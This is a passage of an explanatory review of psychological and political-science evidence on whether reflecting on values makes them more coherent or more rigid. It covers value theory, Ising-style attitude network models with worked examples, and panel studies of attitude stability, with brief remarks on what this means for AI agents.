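# Does reflection make human values more coherent or more rigid? The psychological evidence and its bearing on AI agents

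## What is being asked, and how coherence and rigidity are measured

When people think hard about what matters to them, their values may fit together better, but they may also become less willing to change their minds. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both effects since the 1950s, using surveys that follow the same people for years, comparisons of experts with the general public, and experiments. The effects are easy to confuse because someone with well-ordered values and someone with a closed mind can both answer a questionnaire the same way year after year.

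Suppose Ruth values both loyalty and honesty. She sees her best friend, Dan, steal a smartphone from a shop, and a police officer asks whether she saw anything. Walter Sowden and colleagues presented people with cases like this in ten experiments, which Sowden describes in *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants said they would protect a friend more than a stranger, and the gap widened as the crime became more serious. They knew the friend had done wrong, but they thought lying served both the friend and themselves, and they justified it by saying they would punish the friend themselves. Conflicts between loyalty and law make up about a third of the moral dilemmas people face, according to Baldwin, Berg and colleagues in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (2024).

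Ruth goes home and thinks it over. She may conclude that loyalty does not stretch to covering for a theft, and so give up part of what she used to mean by it. Or she may defend loyalty, and decide that she owes a police officer no candour about her friends. Either conclusion removes the conflict, so either makes her values more coherent. She could also keep both values by reinterpreting one of them. Baldwin and colleagues asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese how loyal it would be to tell the officer the truth. The Japanese rated it about two points higher on a seven-point scale, and their ratings did not depend on how close they were to the culprit. For someone who sees telling the truth as the loyal act, the two values barely collide. (The comparison does not show anyone reasoning their way to that view, only that many people hold it.)

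The political scientist Philip Converse described a similar choice in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). In his example, a voter favours a policy and likes a party that supports it, and then the party switches sides. The voter can think less of the party or change position on the policy. Converse defines whichever attitude changes as the less central of the two. A gain in coherence therefore does not show which belief changed or whether it was the right one to change.

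It also leaves open how Ruth will treat the next good argument against her conclusion. That is a separate matter, so her thinking has four possible results:

| | No more resistant to good reasons | More resistant to good reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Values more coherent** | Ruth decides that honesty outranks loyalty where there is a crime, and would reconsider if someone showed her a case where the rule is cruel | Ruth adopts the same rule and waves every such case away |
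| **Values no more coherent** | Ruth still feels pulled both ways and goes on listening | Ruth still feels pulled both ways, and now bristles when anyone mentions it |

A questionnaire about loyalty and honesty would not show whether Ruth would reconsider her rule. To find out, someone has to present her with the awkward case. The way she thinks about it may also affect her answer. Participants in Sowden's research became more willing to tell the truth about a friend when they thought about the situation in the third person, using their own names instead of "I".

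### Reflection, values, attitudes and goals

Reflection is deliberate thinking about one's own values, attitudes or choices, whether or not someone else prompts it. In *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, the philosopher Byrd (2022) describes it as less automatic and more conscious than other reasoning. In Byrd's example, you leave a tip at lunch that feels right, but your friend looks surprised. You do the sum, find that you forgot your friend's share of the bill, and add some money. On the way out, your friend asks about your political party's latest scandal, and you make excuses, although you condemned the other party for the same thing at the last election. You used reflection first to correct the tip and then to defend your party. Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these uses is typical. Byrd thinks reflection is a tool that people often use to defend beliefs they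 treat as part of who they are.

A value is an abstract ideal that a person treats as important across situations, such as security or equality. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz adds, in *Basic Human Values*, that values are tied to emotion and that people rank them. Most of us, for example, care about both success and kindness but differ in which comes first. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one particular thing, which can be almost anything, such as a candidate, a brand, a painting or a home town (Tormala and Rucker, 2025, *Attitudes*). A goal is an outcome that someone is trying to bring about. Loyalty is one of Ruth's values, her fondness for Dan is an attitude, and her goal at the shop door may be to keep Dan out of court.

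Coherence is the degree to which a person's values, attitudes and choices fit one another at a given time. Rigidity is resistance to change when there is good reason to change. A researcher can count contradictions without judging the views themselves, but to call people rigid, the researcher must judge that they had good reason to change.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Most large studies of how values change use Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other, and sorts them into four higher-order groups.

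| Higher-order group | Basic values | What people who hold them seek |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; novelty and challenge |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and order; restraint; respect for custom |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status and control; success by society's standards |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close by; the welfare of all people and of nature |
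| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |

In Schwartz's circle of values, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, because acting on one tends to interfere with the other. Seeking novelty tends to erode old customs, and pursuing personal success often gets in the way of others who need help. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 countries. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues have since divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, place hedonism under openness to change because people's answers about pleasure correlate more closely with that group.

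The circle gives a rough standard of coherence. Someone who ranks both power and universalism highest will have trouble acting on both. But the two conflict as motives without logically contradicting each other, and the circle describes tendencies across many people, not every case that one person meets. Values that are usually compatible can still conflict in a particular case, as Ruth's do. Her loyalty fits most easily under benevolence, while telling the officer the truth serves conformity, or perhaps universalism, both of which lie close to benevolence on the circle.

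### Three measures

Rank-order stability and mean-level change both need the same people's answers at two times. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at the first time and at the second. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others, and near 0 if the early order is no guide to the later one. Mean-level change is the shift in the group's average. Here are five invented people who rate the importance of security from 0 to 10 at age 20, with two different ways their answers might turn out at 32:

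| | Age 20 | Age 32, version A | Age 32, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bill | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Cath | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Joe | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Eve | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with age 20 | | 1.0 | −0.1 |

In version A, everyone has come to care more about security, but rank-order stability is perfect. In version B, all five people changed but the average did not, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that nothing had happened. Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998), warn that changes can cancel out in this way in studies of political attitudes. They also warn that noise can lower a correlation. A respondent who carelessly ticks 4 one year and 5 the next lowers it as much as one who has changed their mind. If young people answer more carelessly than old people, they will look more changeable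 than they are.

A related measure compares one person's ordering of values at two times, so it detects a change in that person's priorities regardless of whether other people's changed. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, compared each respondent's ordering of nine values in 2008 and 2020.

Survey researchers usually measure coherence by constraint, which is how well one attitude predicts another. In an invented example, each person in two groups of eight answers questions about welfare spending and taxes.

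| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| More welfare, higher taxes | 4 | 2 |
| More welfare, lower taxes | 0 | 2 |
| Less welfare, higher taxes | 0 | 2 |
| Less welfare, lower taxes | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation between the two attitudes | 1 | 0 |

In group A, anyone who knows a person's view on welfare can name their view on taxes, while in group B knowing the first doesn't help predict the second. The American public of Converse's day was stranger than either group, because people who wanted more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

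Constraint is a property of a group, so nobody can compute it for Ruth alone from two answers. The correlation falls when people work out unusual but sensible combinations of views, and rises when they copy a party's whole list. Converse thought that most constraint comes from such ready-made packages, and that people often learn which views go together without learning why. His best example of an unexpected combination is the Shakers, a religious sect that demanded plain dress, celibacy and withdrawal from the world, but also prized labour-saving inventions and built a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun machines.

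The wording of survey questions also matters. Rapoport (1978) describes a dispute over a rise in constraint in American surveys since the 1950s, which critics attributed to changes in the questions. The share of people who talked about politics in non-ideological terms was almost exactly the same in 1968 as in 1956, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had started to think more ideologically.

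Logical consistency is a stricter test, and it can be applied to individuals. Converse recounts an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without telling them the parts were connected. When the students answered again a week later, their answers contradicted one another less. But few real value conflicts take the form of a syllogism, and Ruth can value both loyalty and honesty without contradicting herself.

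Converse also used "constraint" in a second sense, to mean the chance that changing one belief will force a person to adjust others. Correlations at a single moment cannot measure this, so a researcher has to change one belief and see which others change.

### Why a stable answer does not prove rigidity

Visser and Krosnick point out that the stability of people's views reflects both how open they are to change and how often they encounter something that could change their minds. A person may give the same answer for thirty years because no argument could persuade her otherwise, or because her friends all agree with her and she has never heard an argument against it.

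In the standard example, related by Tormala and Rucker, McGuire found in the 1960s that people were extremely sure of commonplaces such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth daily, but gave way easily when somebody argued against them. They had no practice defending these beliefs. Values may be similar. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, found that merely asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values changed those values.

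A direct challenge is therefore a better test of rigidity. In a telephone survey used by Visser and Krosnick, 1,511 American adults heard about one imaginary country invading another and said whether the United States should send troops. The interviewer then asked whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46 percent said they would. Everyone faced the same challenge, which avoids the problem of unequal opportunity. The other 54 percent were not necessarily rigid, since some may have had sound reasons to discount the United Nations. The researchers therefore took account of how warmly each person felt towards it when they compared age groups. The answers are also people's predictions about themselves, which are weaker evidence than actual changes of mind.

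A failed attempt to change someone's mind needs equally careful interpretation. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a 2015 review, distinguishes people who are motivated to resist from people who simply did not change, since the message may have been poor. The most informative design would give strong arguments to some people and weak arguments to others. Open-minded people should be persuaded by the strong arguments but not the weak ones. People who are persuaded by both are gullible, and only people who are persuaded by neither should be called rigid.

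The distinction matters to researchers who study AI agents, which are systems that use language models to pursue tasks over many steps, sometimes with a memory that lasts between sessions. If an agent remembers its past choices and reasons about its own goals, those goals might become stable. Whether that would be desirable depends on what the goals are and whether good reasons could still change them.

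### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists start from assumptions about how beliefs affect one another and derive the consequences. They can show that thinking could produce coherence and rigidity together, and under what conditions, but data are needed to determine whether people meet those conditions.

The easiest data to collect come from surveying people of different ages once. Gvirtz and colleagues used responses from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken a quiz that matched them to Star Wars characters. If the sixty-year-olds in such a sample care more about security than the twenty-year-olds, age may have changed them, or they may have grown up in harder times and always felt that way. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, argue that only repeated surveys of the same people can separate these explanations. Leijen and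 colleagues used such a panel, which followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven rounds over 12 years. Panels show who changed, when, and in which direction, but the ratings alone don't show how much anyone reflected between rounds or what arguments they heard.

Comparisons between groups come closer to measuring the effect of reflection, because some people think about politics or ethics more than others. But these comparisons can't establish what causes what. Politicians may hold consistent views because they think about them, because they adopted their party's positions as a set, or because people with consistent views are more likely to go into politics.

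Experimenters can settle that question for the situation they set up. If they randomly assign half the participants to think about an attitude and give the rest something else to do, any difference between the halves must come from the thinking or from chance. But a few minutes' thought about one attitude is much smaller in scale than a lifetime of revising one's values. To measure rigidity, experimenters must also present a good argument against the attitude after the thinking. Otherwise, they measure only coherence or how extreme the attitude has become.

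Researchers can also run these experiments on language models, and repeat them far more often than they could with people. If a model's answers match the human pattern, the cause may still differ, because the model could have learned the pattern from human writing, including published accounts of the original experiments.

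## Theory: why thinking about an attitude could make it both consistent and hard to move

*The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) proposes that coherence and rigidity have the same cause. It borrows the concept of entropy, a measure of disorder, from physics. In this theory, an attitude that nobody is thinking about is disorderly, with parts that contradict one another and change from one moment to the next. Thinking about the attitude makes its parts agree and stay as they are. The theory would explain, among other things, why people's attitudes often become more extreme in laboratory studies after they have merely thought about them.

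The theory takes its mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets, as Dalege and Haslbeck explain in *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics*. In a magnet, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks atoms out of line. As the magnet cools, more atoms line up, and it becomes harder to turn any one of them. The theory treats beliefs like atoms and attention like cooling.

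### Energy, temperature and two equations

In this theory, an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that concern the same thing. A coupling between two beliefs is positive if holding one makes a person more likely to hold the other, and negative if it makes them less likely to. For example, "vaccines are safe" has a positive coupling with "vaccines work" and a negative one with "drug companies care only about money".

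Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, give two equations. The first is for the energy of a belief, which stands for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise from holding conflicting thoughts:

H_i = −Σ ω_ij b_i b_j

H_i is the energy of belief i. The person's position on that belief, b_i, runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and b_j is their position on another belief, j. The coupling between the two beliefs is ω_ij. Σ adds up the products for all the other beliefs. If two positions fit their coupling, the product is positive, and the minus sign means that it lowers the energy.

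The second equation gives the probability that a belief will change:

P(change) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔH))

ΔH is the energy the belief would have after the change minus the energy it has now, and e is a constant, about 2.718. β is the inverse of the network's temperature. If β is zero, every change has a probability of one half, so beliefs flip at random. As β becomes very high, beliefs almost always move towards lower energy. The psychological assumption is that attention and thought raise β.

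People can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of Beliefs*, distinguish potential dissonance, which is the conflict itself, from felt dissonance, which arises only when someone attends to the conflict. They add that people can attend to different conflicts. For example, one voter may compare her view of a candidate with her moral beliefs, while another compares his with what he thinks his friends believe.

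### Ruth thinks about Dan

Suppose Ruth believes that her friend Dan is kind, reliable and honest. Each belief scores +1 if she holds it and −1 if she rejects it, and all the couplings are 1, so each belief supports the other two. Then she sees Dan steal a phone. She still thinks he is kind and reliable but no longer thinks he is honest, which puts her in the state (1, 1, −1).

The energy of the belief about honesty is −[(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1)] = 2. If Ruth decided that Dan was honest, the energy would be −[(1 × 1) + (1 × 1)] = −2, so ΔH is −4. Once she is in the consistent state (1, 1, 1), giving up any one belief has a ΔH of +4. The table shows the probability of each change when Ruth reconsiders the belief.

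| Ruth's state | Possible change | ΔH | Little attention (β = 0.25) | More attention (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | Decides that Dan is honest after all | −4 | 73% | 98% |
| (1, 1, 1) | Gives up one of the three beliefs | +4 | 27% | 2% |

The same rise in attention makes Ruth more likely to resolve the inconsistency and less likely to become inconsistent again. In the long run, her three beliefs would all agree 48 percent of the time at the lower level and 95 percent at the higher one.

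Ruth also becomes hard to persuade. Suppose someone convinces her, now in the state (1, 1, 1), that Dan is unreliable. She again has one belief that doesn't fit the others, and at β = 1 she has a 98 percent chance of dropping it the next time she considers it. *On the Practical Uses of Mathematical Theory for Attitude Research* (Orr, Teti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behaviour in a larger but simplified network with one stable pattern. When the network is in or near that pattern, flipping a single belief has almost no effect on the rest, and the belief soon flips back. One flip makes a difference only if about half the beliefs already depart from the pattern. A critic who changed Ruth's beliefs one at a time, with a pause after each, could therefore leave her overall attitude unchanged.

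Ruth's attitude could also settle against Dan. In the state (1, 1, −1), changing her mind about his kindness has a ΔH of zero, because one of the other beliefs supports it and one opposes it, so the chance that she does is 50 percent at any level of attention. If she does, her belief about his reliability becomes the only favourable one, and she may end up thinking badly of him in every respect. If each belief is equally likely to come up for review, she ends up wholly in favour of him about two-thirds of the time and wholly against him otherwise.

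Neither ending is reasonable. Ruth saw the theft, so her best-supported belief is the one that doesn't fit, and it is also the one she is most likely to drop. The model doesn't cover which belief she should give up.

### Adding evidence

The example leaves out evidence from outside the network, as does Dalege and van der Does's energy equation. *Accurate by Being Noisy* (Dalege and van der Maas, 2020) includes a disposition, τ_i, for each belief, which is a pull from outside the network towards agreement or disagreement. The disposition adds −τ_i b_i to the energy, and attention strengthens it along with the couplings.

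Suppose Ruth starts with an entirely good opinion of Dan. Hearing a rumour that he steals pulls her belief in his honesty down with a strength of 1, while seeing him steal pulls it down with a strength of 3.

| Evidence against Dan's honesty | ΔH of giving up the belief | Little attention (β = 0.25) | More attention (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | 27% | 2% |
| A rumour (τ = −1) | +2 | 38% | 12% |
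| Seeing the theft (τ = −3) | −2 | 62% | 88% |

More thought makes Ruth less likely to believe the rumour and more likely to accept what she saw. That is close to how an open-minded person should respond to weak and strong arguments, so the model does not imply that thinking always makes people rigid. But more thought helps her accept evidence only when its pull exceeds the combined pull of her other beliefs, which is 2 here. If she had ten other favourable beliefs about Dan, the evidence would need a pull of more than 10, and thinking harder would make her more likely to explain the theft away.

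A disposition can also strongly influence an attitude without being a good reason to hold it. Dalege and van der Maas's examples of what can shape a disposition include a fearful temperament and frequent news reports of crimes by members of a minority.

They also simulated what reflection does to mixed feelings. Each simulated person had an attitude with 12 parts that all supported one another. Eight parts had moderately positive dispositions, such as a belief in equal rights for a minority, and four had negative ones, such as fear of its members. Dalege and van der Maas raised β from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with 5,000 simulated people at each step.

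The four negative parts matched their dispositions best at a β of 0.9, but they were so unstable at that level that their scores at two points in the simulation correlated at only 0.07. With more reflection (a higher β) they became stable, but the positive majority pulled them away from their dispositions. The positive parts were most accurate at a β of 1.5, where their stability was 0.62. Beyond that, whole attitudes moved towards one extreme or the other, and sometimes became negative even though most parts had positive dispositions. Dalege and van der Maas conclude that the more people reflect on a mixed attitude, the less likely they are to report the mixture accurately. If they are right, a coherent answer after long thought may hide a conflict that a hasty answer would have revealed.

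A single fact can outweigh many others. Van Dessel, De Houwer and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Scientific Status and Limitations*, a commentary on the framework, cite an experiment by Cone and Ferguson in which participants learned many good things about a man called Bob and one very bad thing, for instance that he was a child molester, and disliked him. A modeller could reproduce this result by giving the bad fact a large disposition, but would have to know in advance that it deserved one. Van Dessel and colleagues object that the network's parts have no content, only a positive or negative sign, and that the theory does not explain how people infer the sign from what they know.

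### A test on genetically modified food and vaccines

Dalege and van der Does tested the model on 979 Americans who had at least slight doubts about the safety of either genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Each participant answered questions about one of the two topics. Twelve questions covered moral concerns, such as whether the product was natural or good for children, and eight asked what share of doctors, friends, journalists and other groups thought it was safe.

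Participants answered four times over three waves: once in the first, twice in the second about 20 days later, and once in the third about 10 days after that. Between the two measurements in the second wave, most participants read a short message about the scientific evidence for safety, while the rest read nothing.

Under the theory, filling in questionnaires should draw people's attention to their beliefs and so lower the network's temperature. The estimated temperature did fall for both topics, and it fell most between the first and second measurements, before anyone had read a message. The best-fitting model kept the couplings constant and let only the temperature vary.

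Dalege and van der Does had no direct measure of attention, however, and everyone answered every questionnaire, so practice could explain the fall in temperature. People who have seen the questions before may understand them better, remember what they said and tick fewer boxes carelessly. This is a serious possibility because of how the researchers estimated temperature. They interpret the fall as a sign that the beliefs became more interdependent. But in their formula, the couplings alone determine the correlations between beliefs, while the values that represent temperature determine how widely the answers vary. With the couplings held constant, a lower temperature means that people's answers strayed less from their own averages, which is what practice would produce.

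Three of the four measurements also fell within about 10 days, so they dominate each person's average. If opinions drift at all, the answers from the first wave will lie furthest from that average, whether or not people paid more attention later. A group that first saw the questions in the second wave would have helped to separate the effect of drift from that of greater attention.

The model also implies that people with more dissonance are more likely to change. Those whose beliefs had higher energy before the message did change more after it, but the correlations were weak (0.12 for food and 0.16 for vaccines), so energy accounted for about 1 to 3 percent of the differences in how much people changed. On average, people's beliefs also had lower energy after the message than before. Careless answers could produce some of this too, because a mistaken answer raises a person's energy at one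 measurement and disappears at the next. The analysis excluded people who read no message, so it doesn't show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Every message said the product was safe, yet 42 percent of participants became more sceptical, almost as many as the 46 percent who became more accepting. This fits a model in which people can become consistent by either accepting or rejecting the product. However, random variation in the answers would also produce changes in both directions, so the result is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

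Participants with higher energy reported feeling more uneasy about the topic, but only if they were neutral or favourable towards the product. Dalege and van der Does suggest that the sceptics felt uneasy because they knew that scientists were running the study and probably disagreed with them.

### Can a questionnaire freeze an attitude?

If answering questions lowers the temperature, measuring an attitude before trying to change it may make it harder to change. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a proposal for an experiment on this problem, starts from the idea that new information shifts uninvolved people's opinions gradually, while involved people hold all-or-nothing opinions that take more information to change. A questionnaire could make uninvolved people involved just before they hear the argument. Questions asked afterwards could instead help a new opinion last.

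The proposed experiment extends a standard design in which half the participants answer questions at the start, and some people in each half then receive a persuasive message while the rest receive none. It adds groups with a longer gap before the message or before the final questions, to find out how quickly any freezing wears off. The design would also help distinguish freezing from the effects of practice. Practice might make answers more consistent, but there is no obvious reason why it should make people harder to persuade, so the freezing account would gain support if the message worked less well on those who had answered questions first.

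### How a passing effect could last

In the original theory, the effect of thinking is temporary. When Ruth stops thinking about Dan, β falls and her beliefs loosen again. The theory therefore does not easily explain convictions that last for decades, though Dalege and van der Maas argue that people think about important attitudes often enough to keep them consistent all the time.

*The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* offers another answer by adding Hebbian learning, a rule from neural network research that strengthens the coupling between two beliefs when they agree and weakens it when they disagree. High attention keeps Ruth's beliefs in agreement, and the longer they agree, the stronger their couplings become. If all her couplings double from 1 to 2, her chance of giving up a belief drops from 27 to 12 percent, even at the low attention level of β = 0.25. Doubling the couplings has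 the same effect in the equation as doubling β, but the stronger couplings remain when her attention moves elsewhere.

Learning also helps explain why the couplings are compatible, which the original theory left open. Suppose Ruth associates kindness with both reliability and honesty, but thinks reliable people are seldom honest. No set of answers can satisfy all three couplings, so thinking cannot remove the conflict unless the couplings change. In simulations of the learning model, high attention pushes a network towards couplings that can all be satisfied together.

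The same rule would allow Ruth to keep her awkward belief. If she went on thinking that Dan is kind and reliable but dishonest, the couplings between honesty and the other two beliefs would weaken and eventually turn negative. She would come to see him as a lovable rogue, and her beliefs about him would no longer conflict. This would happen only if the couplings changed before the belief did.

Before this model, Read and Monroe had already built a neural network of dissonance that included a form of Hebbian learning, because earlier networks could represent only short-lived changes of attitude.

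### Criticism of the network models

Read and Monroe's work uses constraint-satisfaction models, in which beliefs adjust to one another until they fit as well as they can. Orr, Teti and colleagues consider the newer network models very close relatives of these. They see the real novelty in the attempt to predict an attitude's behavior from the structure of its network. Dalege, Galesic and Olsson accept that they could have built their theory on constraint satisfaction. They chose physics because it shows how large patterns emerge from small interactions, and because other researchers had already used it to model minds and societies. They also warn against forcing the assumptions of physics on human psychology where they don't apply.

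*The relation between structure and dynamics in psychological networks of attitudes* reports little support, from mathematical analysis and simulations, for the claim that a belief's position in the network reveals how far a change in it will spread. It also reports little support for the claim that attitudes are as consistent and accurate as possible when a few steps connect any two beliefs in the network. Both claims try to predict behaviour from structure, and neither turned out to follow from the theory. They do not concern attention, so the argument about temperature still stands.

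Another objection is that the original attitude network learns poorly. In *A Comparison of Two Memory Models of Attitude Retrieval*, Orr, Lebiere and colleagues (2024) gave 5,728 Americans' answers to ten questions about Barack Obama to both the network and ACT-R, a general model of human memory. In the most common pattern, 23 percent of respondents said Obama made them angry and afraid and rejected all eight favourable statements. The reverse pattern came second, at 13 percent. With moderate noise, ACT-R produced the hostile pattern 56 times in 100 and the favourable one 31 times. The network nearly reversed those proportions, with 33 hostile and 59 favourable.

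The network also responded less well to cues. When Orr, Lebiere and colleagues prompted the models with "makes you feel afraid", ACT-R mostly returned the hostile pattern, while the network returned a mixture of the two patterns. The comparison is somewhat artificial because it treats thousands of people's answers as if one person had encountered them all. It also tests the original network model, which estimates its couplings from survey data, rather than the later version with Hebbian learning.

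The computer scientist Mark Daley raises a more basic problem in *Circe's Victims* (2018). Ising models are so flexible that they can carry out any computation, so expressing a theory of attitudes as an Ising model shows only that a computer could run the theory. Daley thinks the idea of disorderly attitudes may still be valuable, but it needs support from evidence about people.

### Larger surveys

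Van Dessel and colleagues tested two of the theory's predictions using data from 155,913 participants and 190 pairs of topics, such as Democrats and Republicans. Participants took a timed sorting task that measures attitudes indirectly. As predicted, the task gave more internally consistent results for topics that people said they thought about more often, though how often people thought about a topic explained only about 5 percent of the differences in consistency between topics.

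The other prediction, that attitudes are more extreme when people have time to think than when they answer quickly, failed. Participants rated their feelings on reflection as slightly less extreme than their gut feelings. The study did not test this prediction directly, because the same people reported both kinds of feeling and nobody manipulated how long they thought. Dalege and van der Maas later cited the first result in support of their theory and did not discuss the second.

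*The polarization within and across individuals* (2020) introduced a related model that extends the theory from single people to whole societies. The model replaces attention with involvement, meaning how much an issue matters to someone. Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues tested it in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025), using five large surveys from 79 countries. More involved people did tend to hold more extreme attitudes. The model's more detailed predictions held for attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. But for political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either made no difference or produced patterns that contradicted the model.

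One possible reason is that "politics" and "the European Union" are broad subjects, and someone may care deeply about one part and hardly at all about the rest. Involvement is also an imperfect measure of how much someone has thought about a subject. A person can care a lot about vaccines without ever reconsidering their view of them, and may have started to care only after adopting an extreme view.

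## Panel studies: what happens to values as people age

If repeated thought strengthens the links between a person's beliefs, as the learning version of the network theory implies, attitudes should become steadier and more closely linked over the years, a combination researchers call crystallization. The theory does not predict at what age this happens, but two older hypotheses do. The impressionable-years hypothesis is that people change their attitudes easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become resistant to change and stay that way. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that resistance grows gradually throughout life.

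Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested both hypotheses using American election surveys that questioned the same voters repeatedly in 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. They estimated noise (careless or mistaken answers) separately from real changes of mind. This is possible with three interviews because noise lowers the correlation between any two of them by about the same amount, while real change lowers it more when the interviews are further apart. The results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis and contradicted increasing persistence. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to noise and found no increase in real change.

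Young people may change more readily because they give new information more weight, or because they encounter more of it as they leave home and meet new people. *Opening "Openness to Change"* separates the two explanations using the Watergate scandal, which Americans of all ages heard about. Young adults were still more sensitive to it when exposure was held constant, so having more new experiences doesn't fully explain why they change more.

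### The class of 1965

*The Persistence of the Past* (Jennings and Stoker, 2001) follows Americans who were finishing high school in 1965. Of the 1,669 students in the original national survey, 935 took part again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, at ages of about 26, 35 and 50. Those who left the study had differed only modestly in 1965 from those who stayed. The first interval, from 1965 to 1973, included the Vietnam War, political assassinations, and the civil rights and women's movements.

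For seven attitudes measured all four times, stability rose substantially between the first interval and the second. It mostly held at that level in the third interval, even though that one lasted 15 years. The students' parents were generally slightly more stable between 1973 and 1982, when their average age went from 54 to 63, than they had been before. Stability therefore rose mostly in early adulthood, but may have kept rising slowly long afterwards.

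To see whether taking part in politics made a difference, Jennings and Stoker asked in 1973 which of nine kinds of political activity each person had tried since 1965. The list ranged from displaying a campaign button to joining a protest. Anyone who had done more than one counted as active, a low threshold that 53 percent of the sample met. The table shows how well people's party identification at the start of each interval predicted their identification at the end.

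| Group | 1965–73, ages 18 to 26 | 1973–82, ages 26 to 35 |
|---|---|---|
| More active | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Less active | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The active group was less stable at first and then caught up. Its trust in government, its views on school prayer, and its preference between big business and labour unions were also less stable at first, but in later years it was usually the more stable group. On questions first asked in 1973, the active group was more stable in 13 of 16 comparisons, with especially large differences on government aid to minorities, help with jobs and the rights of people accused of crimes.

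The active group's attitudes also became more coherent. In 1965, people's views on issues were only weakly correlated with their party, about equally so in both groups. By 1973 the correlations were considerably stronger in the active group, while most of those in the less active group were barely distinguishable from zero. The less active group later narrowed the gap on some issues, perhaps because some of its members took up politics in middle age. For most issues, attitudes at 26 also predicted party and ideology at 50 better in the active group, with correlations 50 to 100 percent higher.

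Politically involved people's views changed more than other people's before they settled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people just cling to what they already think. But the study cannot show that political activity caused either the change or the later stability. Someone might have joined a protest because their views were already shifting, and college students may have had more opportunities to protest as well as more education. Jennings and Stoker did not try to separate these influences. Political activity is also a poor measure of reflection, since a person can wear a button without thinking much about it.

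### Where the coherence came from

The class of 1965 increasingly connected their party with their views on race, women's rights and social services, which the parties argued about, but not with their views on the rights of accused people, which politicians rarely discussed. Democrats in the sample were more isolationist than Republicans in 1973 and 1982, but by 1997 Republicans were more isolationist, after prominent members of their party had taken up that position.

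This pattern supports Converse's view that much constraint comes from ready-made packages of beliefs. People may have thought carefully about which party suited them, but the parties largely determined which views went together.

Older Americans had learned different combinations of party and issue positions. Jennings and Stoker used separate election surveys to compare how strongly party was connected to support for government aid to minorities in each generation. Their coefficient is zero when there is no connection. Among people born from 1944 to 1950, it rose from 0.08 in 1972 to 0.45 in 1996. It rose less among those born from 1904 to 1932, from 0.14 to 0.33. On labour unions, an issue that had divided the parties for much longer, the connection was strongest among the oldest people.

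Attitudes to the military are an even clearer example. In 1996, Americans aged 74 and over who liked the military tended to lean Democratic, while in the generation that came of age during the Vietnam War, people who liked it tended to lean Republican. Both generations had coherent attitudes, but those of the older generation reflected the politics of its youth. Keeping the old association would be rigid only if its members had good reason to give it up.

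Middle age did not make every attitude stable. The views of the class of 1965's parents on the women's liberation movement and on legalizing marijuana were much less stable than their children's. Both issues became prominent when the parents were already middle-aged, so they had no long-held position on either.

### Lasting and passing changes

A correlation between two interviews doesn't show whether people who changed their answers kept the new ones. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of what happens after an answer changes. In the settled-dispositions model, each person's answers vary around a fixed baseline. In the active-updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else changes the answer again.

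Suppose Ruth rates the importance of loyalty at 8 out of 10 in one interview and at 4 two years later. If her disposition is settled, the best guess for her third answer is the average of the first two, which is 6. If she has updated her view, the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two possibilities in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, E(y₃) is the expected value of the third, and α is a constant. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and approaches 1 if they are very consistent. φ is the second answer's share of the predictive weight. The table gives the prediction for Ruth if α is 0 and β is 1.

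| φ | Predicted third answer | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Both earlier answers are equally informative, so changes tend not to last |
| 0.62 | 5.5 | The more recent answer is somewhat more informative, so a few changes last |
| 1 | 4 | Only the more recent answer matters, so changes last |

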